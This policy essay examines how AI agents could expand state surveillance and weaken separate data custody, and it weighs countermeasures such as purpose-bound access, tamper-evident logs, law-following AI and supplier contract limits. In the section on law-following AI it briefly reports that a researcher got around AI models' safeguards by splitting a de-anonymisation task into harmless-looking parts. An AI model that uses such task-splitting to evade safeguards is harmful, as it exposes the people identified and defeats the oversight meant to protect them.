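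A ban on merged databases would not stop this. The German federal bill, for example, forbids the police to connect their platform directly to most civilian registers but lets them automate individual queries. Making the same lookups by hand would take an officer an hour per person, which would limit how many people an office could check, but an AI agent could check every claimant overnight.

Lawmakers could respond by treating all the queries for one task as a single analysis that needs its own legal basis. The Dutch court moved toward this approach when it objected that nobody had independently reviewed SyRI's combined search. Keeping the systems separate still helps, because whoever runs the civil register can see thousands of requests arriving and can cap or refuse them. That protection disappears if the agency running the agent also controls the registers.

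### Fewer officials who might refuse

Large searches used to need the cooperation of many clerks, lawyers and technicians. The census director William Lane Austin resisted opening census records, and IRS staff twice turned ICE down after their acting head resigned. Employees also tell outsiders what is going on. Much of what the public knows about who can open ICE's ELITE app comes from officials who spoke to a reporter.

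These refusals mostly just caused delays, since Austin lost his job and ICE's third request succeeded. Other officials cooperate, as the head of the Dutch registration office did under German occupation. But delay can matter a great deal. ICE got far fewer addresses than it wanted, partly because IRS staff insisted on the statute's conditions.

If an agent handles the whole process, a minister may need only a few people to configure it. That would leave fewer officials who could resign or call a journalist, and an ordinary program would not do so in their place. This effect is the hardest of the four to measure, but it may be the most dangerous, because it removes a check that works even when the formal rules have failed.

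### Screening 80 million people

Suppose a government screens 80 million people to find 1,000 who are planning serious violence. Its system detects 90 percent of them, so it finds 900 and misses 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who are real targets is therefore:

900 ÷ (900 + 79,999,000 × false-alarm rate)

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Real targets among everyone flagged |
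|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 800,000 | 1 in 890 |
| 0.01% | About 8,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.001% | About 800 | Just over half |

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate makes the system almost useless. If checking each flagged person took an hour, one officer would need more than 400 years. At 0.01 percent, a small team could finish in a few months.

The result also depends on how many people the system screens. Suppose specific facts narrow the search to 10,000 people, ten of whom are real targets. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the system would flag nine targets and about 100 innocent people, so about one in 12 of those flagged would be a real target. Legal thresholds, such as requiring an identifiable danger, are therefore useful in practice because they can exclude most innocent people before the software runs.

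Better AI can resolve much of the objection about errors. A government could reasonably argue that brief, discreet checks on 8,000 innocent people are justified if they help find 900 who are planning violence.

Suppose the government is looking for 1,000 people organising a lawful strike. A perfect system would give it exactly the list it wanted, and every improvement in accuracy would make the organisers easier to intimidate. The 79 names the Census Bureau handed over in 1943 were dangerous even if they were correct. Trapp (2026), in *Die Vermessung des Verdachts*, asks what changes when software increasingly helps determine what the state sees and where it directs its attention. Accuracy does not settle that question, because someone still chooses whom to target.

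### What separation still achieves

Separate custody adds time and work to a search, even if the computing itself takes almost none. ICE needed about six months and three formal requests to get addresses from the IRS. If ICE had controlled the tax records itself, it could have run the same search in an afternoon. AI can write a request faster, but the request still needs a real investigation behind it, which AI cannot supply.

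The experiments on anonymous accounts also suggest that limiting how much each record reveals protects people more than having many people in the database. In the Reddit test, at a lower setting where 90 percent of matches were correct, the system found only 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles, but 48.1 percent of those with ten or more films in common. In the LinkedIn test at the same setting, it found 68.3 percent of people among 1,000 accounts and still found 55.2 percent among 89,000.

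A transfer between agencies also leaves evidence in two places. When the IRS sent addresses to ICE, it kept the requests, the script and the results, and its inspector general could examine them without ICE's permission. If one agency controls all the data, it usually controls the evidence too.

Courts can also enforce a specific barrier more easily than a general duty to use AI responsibly. A judge can check whether a request contained a taxpayer's address or named an investigator. But when ICE buys data from a broker, the judge often has no disclosure rule to apply.

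### Technical reinforcements

Software can tie access to a purpose. Before opening a file, an official or AI agent would have to enter a case number and a legal basis, and the system would unlock only the records the case requires. An agent could use the same case number in every system it searches, so that record-keepers can see all its queries together. This would stop a lot of casual misuse. But an official can still enter a false reason, and in Hesse the ministry's view of relevance was so broad that almost any record would have qualified.

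Data labels would have to apply to AI output as well as to the original files. If a model draws on a wiretap and a tax return, its answer should carry the restrictions of both. But a model may use hundreds of records, and an answer that carries all their restrictions may be unusable. That would tempt officials to remove the labels.

Tamper-evident logs make it harder for an agency to hide its past searches. Each entry contains a short code calculated from its own content and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. A court or regulator can keep a copy of the latest code so that the agency cannot secretly recalculate the whole chain. The log still cannot reveal a search that the system never recorded, or show whether the stated reason for a search was true.

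For routine matching, agencies can use a method called private set intersection, which reveals only the people who appear on both lists:

1. The welfare office and the payroll agency each scramble their own list of personal numbers with a secret key.
2. They exchange the scrambled lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key.
3. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a person on both lists ends up with the same code twice.
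4. The agencies compare the codes and learn who is on both lists, but cannot read the other entries.

This method would work well for a narrow check on benefit claims. It would not have protected Medicaid patients from ICE, because the overlap between the two lists is what ICE wanted. An agency could also submit a list of the whole population. Somebody must therefore approve the lists and the purpose. The basic method also fails if the two agencies record the same person's number differently.

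AI can help with audits too. Few regulators have the staff to read the reasons for 14,000 searches a year, but a model could compare every stated reason with the files the officer opened. In *InferPriv* (2026), an assistant uses private memories about a person to draft a reply, and a second model that sees only the reply gets up to three guesses at the person's hidden attributes. An auditor could also test a firewall this way, by giving a model only the data the welfare office may read and checking whether it can guess what is in the health file.

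An auditing model would also raise false alarms and miss clever evasions. It would need broad access to logs and perhaps to the records themselves, so it could become another way around the firewall. An audit achieves little if the regulator lacks the power to stop the search, as Hesse's data protection commissioner did.

### Government AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces officials who might refuse, developers could try to build refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws, reasoning that an agent able to do an expert's work on a computer can also do things that would be illegal if a person did them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critique of the proposal, describes its central innovation as the idea that agents could have legal duties without the full rights of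 a legal person.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before a government entrusts AI agents with its powers, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed to break it.

An agent of this kind could easily have handled ICE's second request to the IRS. It could have checked all 7.3 million entries one by one, which the staff could not do, and it would have sent the request back because the request lacked details that the statute requires.

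Cases where the law is disputed are much harder. In the voter-roll case, a district judge and the Supreme Court read the law differently. An agent should not settle such a question alone. It could pause and ask a lawyer, but a lawyer who works for the same minister may give the answer the minister wants. For bulk searches, the agent should need approval from a court or an independent authority.

A government could also divide an unlawful task into harmless-looking parts. One AI agent might list the people who attended a meeting and another might find their addresses, with neither told what the list was for. Lermen and colleagues describe how another researcher, Li, got around AI models' safeguards by dividing a task in this way, and identified six scientists from the redacted interviews. Attaching a purpose to the whole task would help if the people who assign it describe it honestly.

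The proposal has value as a legal requirement that outsiders can test, but it is weak as a voluntary feature because an agency that dislikes the refusals can retrain the model or buy another.

### Limits set by AI suppliers

In 2026 the US Defense Department changed suppliers because Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

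Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine such scattered data into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He argued that such surveillance can be lawful only because the law has not caught up, so a promise to obey the law is not enough.

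The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to a company deciding how the military may use its tools. On 27 February the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

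Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and the results conflict:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that her order still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier.
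- On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term. It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had repeatedly blocked tasks that government users requested.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

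The Pentagon found alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause that forbids the Pentagon to use its system "intentionally" to spy on Americans in the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the clause also covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

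On paper, this covers the purchases that worried Amodei. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken it, because an agency may collect Americans' data incidentally as part of a larger dataset. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) adds that the contract refers to existing laws and department policies, and that the department could change its policies later.

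Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. One supplier's refusal therefore delayed the government and started a public debate but did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. A refusal by every capable supplier would be more effective, at least until the government built its own model or used one that anyone can download.

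Such refusals also face a reasonable democratic objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for a conservative think tank, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) supports Anthropic, but objects to leaving people's protection from surveillance to "closed-door contract negotiations" and calls on Congress to pass statutory safeguards. Both criticisms point to the main defect of contract terms as firewalls, which is that voters did not choose them and the people under surveillance usually cannot enforce them.

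Suppliers can also help extend enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *Why Palantir’s ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law* introduces a law review article, co-written by Sharma, which argues that private vendors have become a third governing power in American immigration because they turn policy into code. A supplier's freedom to refuse government requests offers little protection if its business depends on accepting them.

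### Repeal and defiance

The hardest objection to a legal firewall is that a legislature can repeal it and an executive can ignore it. Congress opened the census in 1942, and a technical barrier would not have made that disclosure unlawful. Strong AI makes sudden repeal more dangerous because a government could analyse the newly available records on the day the repeal takes effect.

Repeal is still politically risky. The first attempt to open the American census failed partly because an election was coming, and more than two years passed before Congress changed the law. A constitutional right makes repeal harder, and deleting records protects people even if the right later disappears. The best time to delete records or decide not to collect them is therefore while the government can still be trusted with them.

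Defiance of court orders is harder to prevent. CMS sent ICE Medicaid data that a judge had told it not to share, and DOGE staff gained access to Social Security data after a court had forbidden it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, argues that courts should stop presuming that officials act properly once a government repeatedly misleads judges or treats their orders as optional. The Social Security case supports this argument, because the government had to correct its account months later. Judges could demand logs and outside inspections instead of accepting an official's word that a file has been deleted.

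Encryption could slow a government that tried to defy the separation rules. If an archive needed three keys to open, held by the agency, a court and a state government, a minister could not get in by ordering one administrator to change a permission. This arrangement suits old records better than a benefit system that staff use all day. Parliament could order the holders to surrender their keys, and a government prepared to use force could take them.

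Independent record-keepers offer similar protection without special technology. The American states have their own lawyers and budgets, and their lawsuit exposed the stray copies of the Medicaid data. But the federal government already had that data because the states must send it. Local custody protects people only if the central government does not receive a full copy.

Bull is right that no data protection rule can stop a government whose officials systematically disregard the law. Most of the cases here involve governments that break or stretch some rules but still obey many court orders. Such rules can delay, expose and sometimes stop a government like that, as long as it still needs cooperation from people it does not fully control. That is a good reason to require an independent person's approval for bulk access, even where an AI system could check the paperwork more accurately.
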